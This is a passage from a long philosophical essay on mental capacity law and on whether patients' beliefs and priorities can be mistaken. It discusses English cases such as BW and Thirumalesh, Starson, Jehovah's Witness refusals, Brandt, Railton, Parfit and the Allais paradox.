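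Judge Hilder disagreed. The accommodation provider had said that BW would have to leave if she attacked staff again, but Dr Sheehan had never asked BW about losing her home. He also hadn't explored what would happen if her sister knew too little to argue for the care BW needed. The local authority appealed, relying on *Thirumalesh*. In June 2026 Mrs Justice Lieven rejected all its grounds. She thought the loss of BW's home was an obvious and reasonably foreseeable consequence of stopping the drug, so it was part of the relevant information. She distinguished *Thirumalesh* because the experts there had all agreed, whereas here a single expert had left out something important.

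This was a good reason to give Dr Sheehan's opinion less weight. It is a weaker reason for finding that BW lacked capacity, because an assessor's failure to ask about a consequence does not show that the person is unable to understand it. Theis had said in CT's case that assessors should share the relevant information and help the person understand it, and not expect the person to identify it unprompted. Someone could have told BW what the provider had said and then asked her again. Her answer about prison and hospital also suggests she knew that she could lose her home if she was violent. Hilder had other evidence, including reports from carers and earlier assessments that found incapacity in related matters, and was working under time pressure because the next injection was due. Even so, her published reasons identify the gaps in the assessment more clearly than any inability on BW's part.

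### Why people do not believe what doctors tell them

A patient may not share a doctor's belief only because nobody has explained it properly. This kind of ignorance is not evidence about capacity either way until someone has tried an explanation suited to the person, and if the explanation works, the problem is solved. BW may have been in this position about her accommodation.

Distrust is different, because the patient understands the claim but doubts the person making it. Repeating the explanation may not help, but a second opinion from someone the patient trusts might. Distrust can be reasonable. Sudiksha had heard her doctors predict her death and then survived, although surviving two crises did not make her likely to survive a third. Distrust can also be quite unreasonable without affecting capacity. In *Court rules that patients have a right to disbelieve doctors*, Wilkinson, Moore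 and Wellesley give the example of a vaccine sceptic who disbelieves every health professional but can still decide whether to have a vaccine.

Their article is a plain-language version of the argument in a 2025 *Journal of Medical Ethics* commentary on Sudiksha's case. They focus on beliefs that a person's priorities help to sustain, such as hope. They argue that what people value affects what they believe and whom they can believe, and that a patient's values are never a reason to overrule the patient. In their view, Sudiksha's belief came from her desire to survive, so it expressed her autonomy and did not threaten it.

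This seems right about Sudiksha but too generous as a general rule. A patient might want above all to die at home with her children, yet stay in intensive care because she cannot bear to believe that she is dying. Her hope comes from something she cares about, but it keeps her from something she cares about more. The correction test shows how the two cases differ. This patient would go home if she believed the prognosis, but it is less clear that Sudiksha would have chosen differently. Sudiksha put her chance of recovery at no more than 50%, and the true figure was far lower. But she also said that everything had to be tried, which suggests that the attempt was part of what she wanted. If so, a correct belief about the odds might not have changed her choice. The law would leave both patients free to decide, but the patient who wants to die at home is making a mistake that her doctors should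 try hard to correct.

Wilkinson and colleagues also distinguish people who are able to believe something but choose not to from people who are unable to believe it, and say that only the second group may lack capacity. But people rarely choose their beliefs. Most readers could not make themselves believe that Paris is in Spain, even for a large reward, and their capacity is not in doubt. It would be better to ask what prevents the belief. Ordinary evidence stops someone from believing that Paris is in Spain, and loyalty or hope may stop a patient from believing a prognosis. An illness may also stop them, and the Act allows a finding of incapacity only in that case.

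### Delusion and the failure to appreciate

Psychiatrists do not call every stubborn false belief a delusion. In the American Psychiatric Association's traditional definition, a delusion is a false belief that someone holds firmly despite obvious proof to the contrary, and that other members of their culture or subculture do not ordinarily accept. Dr Mynors-Wallis relied on a similar idea when he said that Sudiksha was not deluded. Her beliefs were false, but they had an understandable basis and matched those of the family she loved and trusted. A delusion may not have to be false. Psychiatrists have long discussed the example of a man who is certain that his wife is unfaithful because of how the cutlery is arranged, and his reasoning is no healthier if she is in fact having an affair.

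A person with a delusion may still be able to make a particular decision. The man in *Re C* wrongly believed that he had had a distinguished career in medicine, but Thorpe found that he could refuse the amputation. His delusion did not prevent him from understanding what might happen to his foot or from deciding what to do about it.

*Assessing Competence to Consent to Treatment* (Grisso and Appelbaum, 1998) sets three conditions for finding that a patient fails to appreciate their situation, meaning that they don't see that the information applies to them. The patient's belief must be substantially irrational or unrealistic, or a considerable distortion of reality; it must result from impaired thinking or emotion; and it must be relevant to the treatment decision. A patient who believes that her surgeon is an impostor sent to kill her meets all three if the belief comes from psychosis. Sudiksha's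 belief was certainly relevant, and one could argue about how unrealistic it was, but on the evidence of the psychiatrists who met her, it did not result from any impairment.

Under the statute in the Canadian province of Ontario, a patient must be able to understand the relevant information and "able to appreciate the reasonably foreseeable consequences" of deciding or not deciding, as quoted by the law firm Harper Grey. The leading case is the Supreme Court of Canada's *Starson v. Swayze* (2003). Scott Starson, who had a passion for physics, refused medication for bipolar disorder because he feared that it would dull his thinking. He accepted that his mind worked unusually but not that he was ill. His doctors and Ontario's Consent and Capacity Board found him incapable. A court overturned the Board's decision, and the Supreme Court upheld that result by six votes to three.

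According to the summary by Global Health Rights, the majority held that a patient must acknowledge the symptoms and the effects of treatment, but need not accept the doctor's diagnosis or think of the condition as a bad thing. It also held that a patient must be able to appreciate the consequences, even if he doesn't actually do so. This helps someone like BW, since a patient may not appreciate a consequence because nobody has mentioned it. But if doctors have explained something many times and the patient still doesn't see it, it starts to look as if he can't. The dissenting judges thought the Board was entitled to consider how Starson actually behaved when deciding whether he was able to understand his illness.

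The courts in *Starson* and *CT* reached similar conclusions about patients who reject a diagnosis, under different statutes. Ontario's test, unlike the English one, does not separately require an impairment of the mind or brain, so the outcome depends on how a court interprets the word "appreciate".

### Refusing blood

Jehovah's Witnesses believe that the Bible forbids taking in blood, and many refuse transfusions even if they will die without one. A Witness may agree with the surgeon about every medical fact, and in that respect she resembles Patient C, who knows the odds and cares about something else. But she believes that God has forbidden transfusions, and nobody can support that belief with the kind of evidence that supports a survival rate. If the belief is false and her refusal depends on it, she is closer to Patient A.

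We cannot use the correction test to settle which of them she resembles, because we would have to replace her false belief with a true one, and a court cannot establish the truth about what God commands. The answer would also vary from one Witness to another. Some would presumably accept blood at once if they lost their faith, but others might still refuse out of loyalty to their family and congregation, a priority that could outlast the belief.

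The philosophers Julian Savulescu and Richard Momeyer (1997) defend a demanding view of such refusals in *Should Informed Consent Be Based on Rational Beliefs?* They argue that we inform patients because people are more autonomous when they hold true beliefs about what they are choosing. But information produces true beliefs only in people who think about it rationally, so anyone who cares about informing patients should also care about how patients reason. On this view, an autonomous choice may be irrational, but it should rest on rational beliefs, and they argue that the Witness's refusal does not.

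They think doctors should help patients reason better and not abandon them to irrationality, which could include questioning the beliefs behind a refusal. But they stop short of saying that doctors should compel Witnesses to accept blood. This is consistent, because the ideal of consent they describe is not the minimum a patient must meet to keep the right to decide. Few people meet the ideal for every belief behind a major decision. Their advice would still be awkward to follow. A surgeon has no special knowledge of scripture, and a frightened patient who depends on the surgeon may feel pressured even if the surgeon only intends a discussion. It seems reasonable for a doctor to ask whether the patient really holds the belief and has thought about what follows from it, and to offer a private conversation in case relatives are influencing her. Arguing about whether the belief is true is harder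 to justify.

### Can the law exempt only religious beliefs?

If capacity required rational belief, many religious patients would lack capacity. But if rational belief isn't required, it is hard to see why a patient with an equally unsupported secular belief should lose the right to decide. Adrienne Martin discusses this problem in *Tales Publicly Allowed* (2007). Her title comes from Thomas Hobbes, who defined religion as the fear of invisible powers imagined from tales that are publicly allowed, and superstition as the same fear when the tales are not allowed. The worry is that doctors and judges have no better reason than public acceptance for treating a Jehovah's Witness differently from someone with a private belief about blood.

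An English judge came close to Hobbes's distinction in 2014, in *Nottinghamshire Healthcare NHS Trust v RC*. RC was a detained patient with a personality disorder who seriously harmed himself and, as a Jehovah's Witness, refused blood. Mr Justice Mostyn found that he had capacity, and thought it would be an extreme case of unintended consequences if a firm tenet of an accepted religion could put someone's capacity in doubt. Few people would disagree about the Witnesses, but reasoning that depends on a religion being accepted might not protect a patient who belonged to a new religion with twelve members, even if the patient's beliefs were as sincere as a Witness's and had equally little evidence behind them.

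One could instead exempt any belief that a community shares, as the psychiatric definition of delusion does. This avoids having to define religion. That a belief is shared is also some evidence that a person acquired it in a normal way, because people who learn a belief from those around them usually have. The exemption would protect Sudiksha, whose family agreed with her, and a vaccine sceptic with a large online following. But it would not protect an eccentric who had worked out an odd theory about blood on their own, even though having an original idea is not an impairment.

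A better approach is to look at what causes the belief. Grisso and Appelbaum's second condition does this, as does the Act's requirement that an impairment cause the inability to decide. The Witness, the sceptic and the eccentric then all keep the right to refuse, unless an impairment prevents them from understanding and weighing the information. This approach needs no religious exemption, and it would not protect a belief that came from psychosis just because the belief was religious. If a man with no previous interest in religion stops sleeping, starts hearing voices and announces that God has forbidden him to take blood, the timing and the other symptoms are reasons to suspect illness. A woman with schizophrenia who has been a Witness for thirty years may hold the same belief for reasons unrelated to her illness. An assessor can tell these two patients apart without deciding whether the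 belief is true.

So the law can protect religious refusals, but it has no good way to do so without also protecting many other beliefs that lack evidence. Some people will refuse treatment and die because of a theory they found on the internet, and the law will treat their refusals as it treats a Witness's. Looking at the causes of a belief is also harder when an assessor cannot separate the belief from the illness. The strangeness of the belief may then become the main evidence of illness. Roberts did something similar in Sudiksha's case, when she counted a refusal she found illogical among the signs of an impairment.

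## Can a priority itself be mistaken?

The cases of Sudiksha Thirumalesh and the Jehovah's Witnesses depended on beliefs, which can at least in principle be false. It is harder to say what would be wrong with someone who believes nothing false and reasons well, but cares about the wrong things or cares about some things too much. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can make that kind of error.

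Suppose a woman called Ruth has jaw cancer. Surgeons can almost certainly cure her, but they would have to remove part of her face, and reconstruction would not restore her looks. Without the operation she will die within a year. Ruth has seen photographs, talked to former patients and understood everything her doctors told her. She refuses the operation because she would rather die than lose her looks. Her priorities resemble those of C, the dialysis patient, but in Ruth's case nobody disputes the facts or doubts her capacity. Most people would still think she is choosing badly.

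### Hume's answer

A follower of Hume would look for a false belief or a bad inference behind the refusal. Ruth might think that her husband will leave her when he sees the scars, and if he won't, someone can correct her. If she would still refuse after that, Hume's followers can find her choice terrible and beg her to change it, but they can't say that she has made a mistake. Their best argument is that two people can agree on every fact, reason perfectly and still want different things, and neither can point to anything the other has missed. A critic who still calls Ruth irrational may only be telling her what most people want.

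Hume did have other ways to criticise a choice. He thought that circumstances can make us desire a trivial good more than a great one. By "strength of mind" he meant that calm passions, such as the love of life, prevail over violent ones. If Ruth is refusing in the first horror of the diagnosis, he could say that she lacks strength of mind, and a friend could sensibly ask her to wait. But if she has calmly put her looks first all her life, this criticism doesn't apply.

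The American philosopher Warren Quinn argued that wanting something is not enough to give a person a reason to pursue it. He imagined a man who feels an urge to turn on every radio he sees. The man isn't trying to hear music or the news, and he sees nothing good about having the radios on. Quinn argued that this urge gives him no reason to turn them on. If so, a desire gives a person a reason only if they see some good in what they want, and they can be wrong about that. Ruth easily meets this condition, because everybody understands what is good about being beautiful. Quinn may have shown that Hume's general claim is false, but his example does not show that Ruth is making a mistake.

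Railton (2003) questions the argument from disagreement in an essay first published in 1986 and included in *Facts, Values, and Norms*. People who use the argument usually assume that reason only helps us reach ends we already have. But people also form beliefs to serve their ends, so on this assumption reason couldn't compel people to accept the findings of science when ignoring the evidence would serve their ends better. We don't conclude from this that science has no facts to discover, and Railton thinks there can likewise be facts about what is good for a person. This answers one objection to the idea that priorities can be mistaken, but we still need a standard by which Ruth could be wrong.

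### Coherence

One way to judge one of Ruth's priorities is by whether it is coherent with her others. The main attraction of this approach is that critics don't have to bring in their own values. The clearest failure of coherence is a circle, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If they have A and will pay £1 for each swap to something they prefer, a trader can give them C, then B, then A again, leaving them with what they started with but £3 poorer.

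Ruth's preferences can conflict without being circular. Suppose she has always intended to see her youngest daughter through university, and her refusal will prevent that. If someone points this out, she may realise that she was thinking only about her face and had forgotten how much the plan matters to her.

However, wanting two incompatible things is not in itself an error. Ruth wants both to live and to keep her face, as almost anyone in her place would. The philosopher Donald Hubin argues that even a desire that is logically impossible to satisfy need not be irrational. A mathematician can sensibly want to prove a conjecture that is in fact false, if nobody has reason to think it is. Ruth would be mistaken only if she planned on having both, for example by refusing the operation and then enrolling on a three-year course.

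Coherence also doesn't determine which priority should give way. Ruth can become consistent by having the operation or by accepting that she won't see her daughter graduate. A woman who had only ever cared about her looks would pass the test because she would have no other priority to conflict with that one. So the test can help a patient whose priorities conflict, but it gives no reason to object to this woman's choice, which may be the one that worries observers most.

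### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

Other philosophers compare what a person wants with an idealised preference, which is what the person would want if they were fully informed and reasoned without error. This seems sensible because people often want things that turn out badly for them. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible.

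In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the American philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a test of whether a desire is rational, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. He wanted desires to undergo "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic" (quoted in Loeb 1995). The person starts with a desire they already have and gathers any available information that would make a difference to it if they thought about it. This information is limited to the accepted science of the day, other publicly accessible evidence, and logic. The person then brings it to mind repeatedly, as vividly as possible and at suitable moments, without anyone telling them what they ought to want. The desire is rational if it would survive this process and irrational if it would disappear.

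The repetition matters because a feeling can outlast the belief that produced it, as a fear of spiders often does. Brandt thought that many desires persist in this way. People may acquire them from a false belief, the culture around them, one untypical experience, or going without something as children. Perhaps Ruth's mother was affectionate only when Ruth looked pretty. Ruth now knows that her friends aren't like that, but she still feels the need to look pretty. If that need would fade once she had thought about her friends often and vividly enough, Brandt would call it irrational. The correction test would miss this, because it only replaces false beliefs that Ruth still holds.

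Velleman (1988) objects that Brandt's test depends heavily on how a person pictures the facts, since picturing the same facts differently can change what they want. Ruth's surgeon could show her a close-up of a scar every morning, or a film of a former patient laughing at dinner. Both would be accurate, but they might have opposite effects on what she wants, and the facts alone don't determine which one she should watch.

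It is also unclear why surviving the process should make a desire rational. *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter on his theory, argues that his procedure separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, rather than rational desires from irrational ones. For instance, someone who repeatedly pictures plane crashes may stop wanting to travel without having learned that travelling was a mistake. According to the chapter, Brandt's procedure also assumes that analysis and self-scrutiny are better than intuition and spontaneity, though the chapter accepts that rational discussion needs some assumptions like these.

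Loeb objects to restricting the information in Brandt's test to the science of the day, because that makes what is good for a person depend implausibly on when they live. A Victorian's love of cigars could have passed the test simply because nobody yet knew the harm smoking does.

### Railton's informed adviser

Railton removes that restriction and replaces the therapy with an adviser. He imagines an actual person, A, with complete information about their own body, mind, history and circumstances, unlimited imagination, and no errors in working out means to ends. He calls this improved person A+. A+ identifies A's interests by considering what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's actual position. Something is good for A if it would satisfy one of these interests. Railton roughly summarizes a person's good as "what he would want himself to seek if he knew what he were doing".

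His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie can't tell from how he feels that he is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this. He also knows that clear liquids, though unappealing to Lonnie, would soon make him feel better and even ease his homesickness. So Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear liquids.

Lonnie-Plus's knowledge changes what he needs, so we can't learn what is good for Lonnie just by asking what Lonnie-Plus wants for himself. Lonnie may badly need a map of the local pharmacies that Lonnie-Plus has no use for. Philosophers call the error of ignoring such changes the conditional fallacy, and the blog post *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) describes Railton's theory as designed to avoid it. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) gives the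 example of an uneducated labourer whose fully informed version has learned mathematics and wants to work on a difficult problem. That desire has little to do with what would make the labourer's life good.

Ruth-Plus would know how long Ruth would grieve after the operation, what she would come to enjoy, and whether she would ever stop avoiding mirrors. Ruth-Plus might well want Ruth to want the operation, but the procedure does not guarantee this. Railton expects different kinds of life to suit different people, because what is good for each person depends on facts about that person. If Ruth would never again take pleasure in anything, Ruth-Plus might want her to refuse.

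*Ideal Decisions* (2005), a post on the same blog, raises the question of whether, in theories like Railton's, the adviser's choice makes something good for Ruth or the adviser chooses it because it is already good for her. Railton's answer is closer to the second. The facts about Lonnie's body and situation make clear liquids good for him and also explain why Lonnie-Plus would recommend them.

The philosopher David Enoch thinks that people who believe desires create value cannot explain why they idealise those desires. As Sobel presents Enoch's comparison, cleaning a watch makes sense because the correct time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the correct time, there would be nothing to improve. Likewise, if wanting something makes it good, better-informed wants should have no advantage. Sobel replies that information lets people respond to what an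 option is really like. In an ice-cream test, it makes sense for tasters to clear their palates between flavours even if the best flavour for each of them is just the one they like most. This is a good defence of using better-informed desires, but it would not justify giving the adviser different tastes. Two objections from the 1990s also cast doubt on whether anyone could take in all the information and keep the same tastes.

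### Can one adviser understand every life?

Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the approach is unworkable. Nobody can fully know what some lives are like without living them, so the adviser would need to have experienced every life open to Ruth. *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of the paper on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes two ways the adviser might do this. She could live the lives one after another and remember each of them. But a woman who remembers a hundred other lives can't experience a sheltered life as someone who has known nothing else would. Or she could forget each life before beginning the next and recover all the memories at the end. She would then remember having judged the same lives by different standards, and would need another standard to choose between those judgments.

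Rosati (1995), who calls these theories "Ideal Advisor" accounts, has a similar worry about the adviser's character, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her article. Someone can try licorice ice cream and then peach without becoming a different person. But to appreciate both a life of close attention to other people's feelings and a life of not noticing them, the adviser would need sensibilities that do not normally go together. If she could take on either character at will, she might have no character of her own that would lead her to prefer one life to the other. Ruth's adviser would have to feel the full attraction of both a life in which beauty matters most and one in which it hardly matters.

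Norlin doubts that Rosati has proved such an adviser impossible, and suggests asking only what a person would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing. Murphy (1999) also thinks that a theory that requires less information might escape the objection. But requiring less could leave some of the ignorance that the theory was supposed to remove. If Ruth is incapable of imagining contentment without beauty, she may already know everything she is capable of knowing.

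One commenter on *Against utilitarianism* suggests a different reply, that if some well-informed versions of a person would recommend one life and some another, perhaps neither life is better for that person. This seems right, since a theory of well-being doesn't have to rank every pair of lives. But if Ruth's advisers disagreed in this way, the theory would not show that her refusal is a mistake.

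### Why should Ruth care what the adviser wants?

Rosati's other objection, which would apply even if the adviser were possible, is that what is good for a person must connect with something the person cares about, and the adviser may care about different things. In Norlin's summary, a woman who bluntly points out her friends' faults needs empathy to grasp how much this hurts them. An adviser with full information would need that empathy, but the actual person might have none, so she might not care what the adviser wants. *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025) gives the simpler example of David, who would love music if he were fully informed but now feels nothing when he hears it. It is hard to see how going to a music festival tonight would be good for him.

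Ruth could object to her adviser, Ruth-Plus, on the same grounds. Ruth-Plus has come to know many lives in which looks don't matter, and may have stopped caring about looks herself. When Ruth-Plus recommends the operation, Ruth can answer that it is easy to recommend for someone who no longer loves beauty as Ruth does.

According to Shemmer, Rosati accepts that the adviser can have authority despite being a different sort of person, if the adviser's viewpoint addresses the concerns that led someone to seek advice. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, adds that people are already moved partly by their ideals about who to be. If Ruth already wishes she were less vain, advice from a less vain version of herself addresses that wish. The adviser would have much less authority over her if she had no such wish.

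Shemmer also asks what standard the adviser should use. Not every preference Ruth-Plus has about Ruth's life shows what is good for Ruth, because Ruth-Plus might want her to suffer. We could require Ruth-Plus to be benevolent, but benevolence means trying to promote someone's well-being, which the theory was supposed to define. Railton might reply that Ruth-Plus is imagining herself in Ruth's place and would not want to suffer there. That makes malice unlikely, but it leaves open how far she should adjust her own tastes to Ruth's.

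### Experiences that change the person who chooses

The American philosopher L. A. Paul found a related difficulty in ordinary choices. In *Transformative Experience* (2014) she discusses experiences that teach people something they couldn't have learned any other way and also change what they care about. Her examples include having a first child and the imaginary choice to become a vampire. Every vampire recommends it, but people who become vampires start to want what vampires want. Paul argues that we can't make such choices in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and asking how much we would value it, because we don't yet know what the experience would be like and would judge it by different priorities afterwards.

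Ruth's operation may be like this. Suppose that, on the scale where death is 0 and life in full health is 1, Ruth now rates life after the operation at 0.1 and one more year with her face intact at 0.3. Two years after the operation, she would rate her life at 0.8. If she thinks she would still rate it at 0.1, she has a false belief about her future. But she might accept the prediction and still refuse, because she doesn't want to become a woman who no longer minds. In that case she has all the facts, and her present and future selves disagree about how much those facts matter.

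Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* would favour the later judgment. On this view, how good a life is for someone depends on how they feel about it while living it, not on how they would have felt about it otherwise. That counts strongly in favour of the operation. But later approval can't always settle the matter, since a cult might also leave its members delighted to have joined. Getting used to a changed face is much healthier than indoctrination, so Ruth should give her future contentment some weight, though it is less clear that it must outweigh what she cares about now.

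Paul suggests that people facing a transformative choice should ask whether they want to find out who they would become. Ruth can answer that she doesn't. Some of Paul's critics reply that people can learn a good deal from others who have made the same choice. Former patients could tell Ruth a lot about what to expect, but their testimony would not settle whether she should prefer their priorities to her own.

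### Pain on a future Tuesday

The theories of Brandt and Railton both start from what a fully informed person would want, so they leave open the possibility that such a person might want something absurd. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit argued that a concern can be irrational in itself. He imagined a man who cares about pain in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. He has no strange beliefs about Tuesdays, and he knows that the agony will be just as bad and that he will be the one who feels it. When Tuesday comes, he will care about it as much as anyone would.

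Parfit thought this pattern of concern was irrational because it was arbitrary. The fact that a pain will fall on a Tuesday is no reason to mind it less. (Philosophers disagree more about the more common attitude of caring less about pain because it is far away.) Unlike the objection from coherence, this one doesn't require the man to have another priority that conflicts with his indifference. Parfit would still say the man had made an error even if he were indifferent to future Tuesdays all his life and had no wish to change.

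A committed Humean can accept that the man is bizarre but deny that he is irrational. The philosopher Sharon Street defends a position of this kind, arguing that if we imagine the man in enough detail, so that his indifference is consistent and doesn't trouble him, he begins to look more like a very alien creature than a person making a mistake. Street is right that the example is less simple than it first appears. But the man's priority is still about as good a candidate for a mistaken one as anyone has found, because he knows that he will be screaming on Tuesday and treats the name of the day as a reason not to care.

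Ruth's priority is less arbitrary than his. Beauty affects how she sees herself and how other people treat her, and it has given her pleasure for most of her life. The example would apply to her if she were willing to die to save the left side of her face but cared nothing about the right, and could give no reason for the difference. But she has a reason that other people understand, though they disagree with how much weight she gives it. Parfit's argument works best against arbitrary distinctions, and we can't use it to judge when an ordinary concern has grown too strong.

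### Objective accounts

We seem to need a view about how much looks are worth before we can say that Ruth cares too much about hers. Plant (2025), in *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, names three standard theories of well-being: hedonism, desire theories and the objective list. On an objective list theory, some things, typically including friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for people whatever they want. Hedonism is the theory that well-being consists of pleasure minus pain. Plant points out that it doesn't let individuals decide what makes their lives go well either, because pleasure is good for them even if they care more about something else. *The Elements of Well-Being* contrasts pleasure with success using the example of a woman who fails in the central project of her life but never finds out. A hedonist would say that the failure did not make her life worse, while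 an objective list theorist might count it as a loss.

John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) contains a case that is often easier to judge than Ruth's. An intelligent man wants only to count blades of grass in parks and on lawns. Rawls accepted that counting grass is therefore good for the man. Many readers find this hard to believe, even if the man is fully informed and would never want anything else. They think he is missing something, and objective theories can explain what it is.

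On most objective accounts, Ruth is making a serious mistake. After the operation she could still have friends, learn things, enjoy music and watch her daughter grow up, perhaps for thirty years. If she refuses, she will lose all of this within a year. Her looks have value too, and a list of objective goods might well include beauty. But a defender of the list would say that no reasonable weighting could make one year of beauty worth more than thirty years of everything else on it.

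The weights are the hardest part of the list to defend. It is fairly easy to agree that friendship and knowledge are good for people, but much harder to say how much of one makes up for the loss of the other. If Ruth agrees with every item on the list, her critic has to defend a particular set of weights, which is difficult without relying on what most people would choose.

An account of the good life can also describe a life that means nothing to the person who has to live it. According to *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, the thought behind desire theories is that the aims by which we judge a life must not be completely alien to the person's own. Some philosophers therefore combine the two approaches, and hold that friendship or knowledge is fully good for people only if they also value it. On this view, whether the operation would be good for Ruth depends partly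 on whether she would come to value the life it gave her. The combined view also supports the operation if she would, as in the example where she later rates it at 0.8, but probably doesn't if she would spend thirty years wishing she had refused.

### What follows if Ruth is wrong

If an objective account is correct and Ruth's priorities are mistaken, she has a reason to reconsider them, and the people who love her have a reason to argue with her. It doesn't follow that a surgeon may operate without her consent. That conclusion would require a further premise about when one person has the authority to overrule another, and none of these theories includes one.

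This step is larger than theories of idealised preference can make it look. They seem to describe someone who knows better, but Ruth-Plus is imaginary. A surgeon knows more than Ruth about jaws and has seen how other patients recovered, but doesn't have Ruth's history or temperament, so can't speak as Ruth-Plus. Rosati notes that these accounts may give us a standard for judging lives even if we can't use it to make our choices. Proposals that an AI system should act on people's idealised preferences face the same difficulty.

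Railton expects people to judge their own interests better than others can, other things being equal, because they learn from experience. Lonnie feels worse after he drinks the milk. He later tries 7-Up because the sign looks familiar, feels better, and over several trips comes to want clear drinks when he is ill. But Railton admits that this process is unreliable, and it would do little to help Ruth, who can't try the operation and then go back. Her own judgment therefore deserves less confidence here than it would about food or work. This gives her a reason to listen carefully to former patients, though the decision is still hers.

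Shemmer thinks that even an ideal adviser's advice "becomes an imposition" if nobody could justify it, even in principle, to someone the advised person has reason to trust. He imagines that a person's fully informed self has converted to a religion, when the evidence permitted the conversion but did not require it. The convert wants the actual person to convert too, but the actual person has been given no good reason to. If this limit applies to a better-informed version of oneself, it should apply at least as strongly to a stranger.

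Even in the clearest case, showing that a priority is mistaken does not by itself show that someone else may override it. Suppose that the man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays has booked an agonising operation for next Tuesday. A nurse could secretly move it to Wednesday, when it would hardly hurt, and on Tuesday morning he would be glad that she had. But on Monday he asks her to leave the booking alone. She still has to explain why his being wrong about Tuesdays entitles her to make the decision for him.

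## Are impatience, caution and sensitivity to wording mistakes or priorities?

Many people mind pain less when it is a long way off, though probably nobody is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. Researchers have found other common habits that look odd once someone writes down the numbers. People give up a good chance of a large prize to be sure of a smaller one. They choose differently when the same facts are worded differently, and they expect illness to make them much more miserable than it usually does. Psychologists and economists often call these habits biases, which suggests that they are mistakes. Some probably are, but others may come from what people care about, and the same habit can be a mistake in one person and a priority in another.

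### Impatience

Suppose that Maya can have £50 today or £60 in ten days, and she takes the £50. But if she has to choose between £50 in 100 days and £60 in 110 days, she prefers the £60. One formula that produces this pattern divides the amount of money, *A*, by a number that grows with the delay in days, *D*:

value today = *A* / (1 + 0.05*D*)

By this formula, £50 today is worth 50 to Maya, and £60 in ten days is worth 60/1.5, or 40. With both payments delayed by 100 days, the £50 is worth about 8.3 and the £60 about 9.2. If she keeps discounting this way, she will prefer the £60 until 30 days before the £50 is due, when both are worth 20 to her. After that, she will prefer the £50.

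Someone who would rather have $10 today than $20 in a year might still choose $20 in two years over $10 in one year. Urminsky and Zauberman give this example, based on work by the economist Richard Thaler, in a chapter on health decisions. Economists call this pattern hyperbolic discounting or present bias. Urminsky and Zauberman add that researchers have used it to explain why people find self-control difficult.

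Leo is also impatient, but he discounts everything by a constant 3% a day. To him, £60 in ten days is worth about £44, so he takes the £50. With both payments delayed by 100 days, the £50 is worth about £2.40 and the £60 about £2.10, and he still prefers the £50. The extra delay shrinks both values by the same proportion, so it can never change which one he prefers.

Maya's reversal is a good candidate for a mistake. The only thing that changes between her plan and her choice is how close the dates are, and she could predict that she will overturn her plan. It can also lose her money. Suppose she starts with a promise of £50 in 100 days. She would pay 50p now to exchange it for £60 in 110 days, then pay £5 on day 100 to change back. She would end up with £44.50, when she could have had £50 by doing nothing.

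However, we can't tell from the reversal which of her choices is the wrong one. Most people would side with the plan, but Maya made it when both dates were too far off to matter much to her. Some reversals are sensible. Her rent may be due today, or she may doubt that a person who promises her £60 next week will pay. A questionnaire that asks about both pairs of payments on the same day only gives us reason to expect a reversal. To see one, a researcher would have to ask again later.

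Leo never overturns his plans, so his impatience is a better candidate for a priority. But few people could be like him. At 3% a day, £1 million in a year is worth about £15 today, so he would rather have £20 now. If someone actually chose this, we would suspect that he had failed to imagine next year, or that he didn't expect to be alive. Consistency makes Leo's impatience harder to criticise, but it doesn't show that he is right to care so little about his future. Podgorski (2024) observes in *Rationality and Time Bias* that some ways of caring about time are acceptable by common sense and others are not, and that these verdicts are surprisingly hard to justify.

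The bioethicist Dan Brock and the physician Steven Wartman discussed the medical version of this problem in a 1990 article on competent patients who make irrational choices. *Physicians' Responsibility in the Face of Patients' Irrational Decisions* (Lagay, 2001) summarises their argument. Brock and Wartman call a choice irrational if it satisfies the patient's "aims and values less completely than other available choices". One of their examples is a patient who refuses something painful now that would prevent a much worse experience later.

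By Brock and Wartman's own definition, this refusal is irrational only if the patient gives enough weight to the later experience. That is probably true of a patient who has planned for months to have the treatment and cancels on the morning of the appointment. It may not be true of a patient like Leo, who has always put the present first. To call him irrational, Brock and Wartman would need to add that people ought to care about their future whether or not they do.

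### Caution about risk

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices that have troubled decision theorists ever since. Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, presents them with these amounts. The first choice is between:

- L1: a 10% chance of $5 million, and otherwise nothing
- L2: an 11% chance of $1 million, and otherwise nothing

The second choice is between:

- L3: a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million, and a 1% chance of nothing
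- L4: $1 million for certain

Most people prefer L1 to L2 and L4 to L3. Buchak imagines a man called Maurice who explains these preferences. He could end up with nothing under either L1 or L2, so he accepts a slightly lower chance of winning in return for a much larger prize. L4 guarantees him $1 million, and the chance of $5 million in L3 doesn't make up for the possibility of leaving with nothing.

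These preferences conflict with expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, which tells people to weight each outcome by its probability, as the three patients in the operation example did. Write *u* for the value, or utility, of an outcome and let the utility of nothing be 0. Someone who prefers L1 to L2 must then accept that

0.10 × *u*($5m) > 0.11 × *u*($1m)

Someone who prefers L4 to L3 must accept that *u*($1m) is greater than 0.89 × *u*($1m) + 0.10 × *u*($5m). Taking 0.89 × *u*($1m) from both sides leaves

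0.11 × *u*($1m) > 0.10 × *u*($5m)

The two results contradict each other. So Maurice's choices cannot both maximise expected utility, however much or little he values the extra $4 million.

The best argument that Maurice has made a mistake comes from laying out the gambles differently. Ahmed, in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, describes them in terms of a random draw of a whole number from 1 to 100.

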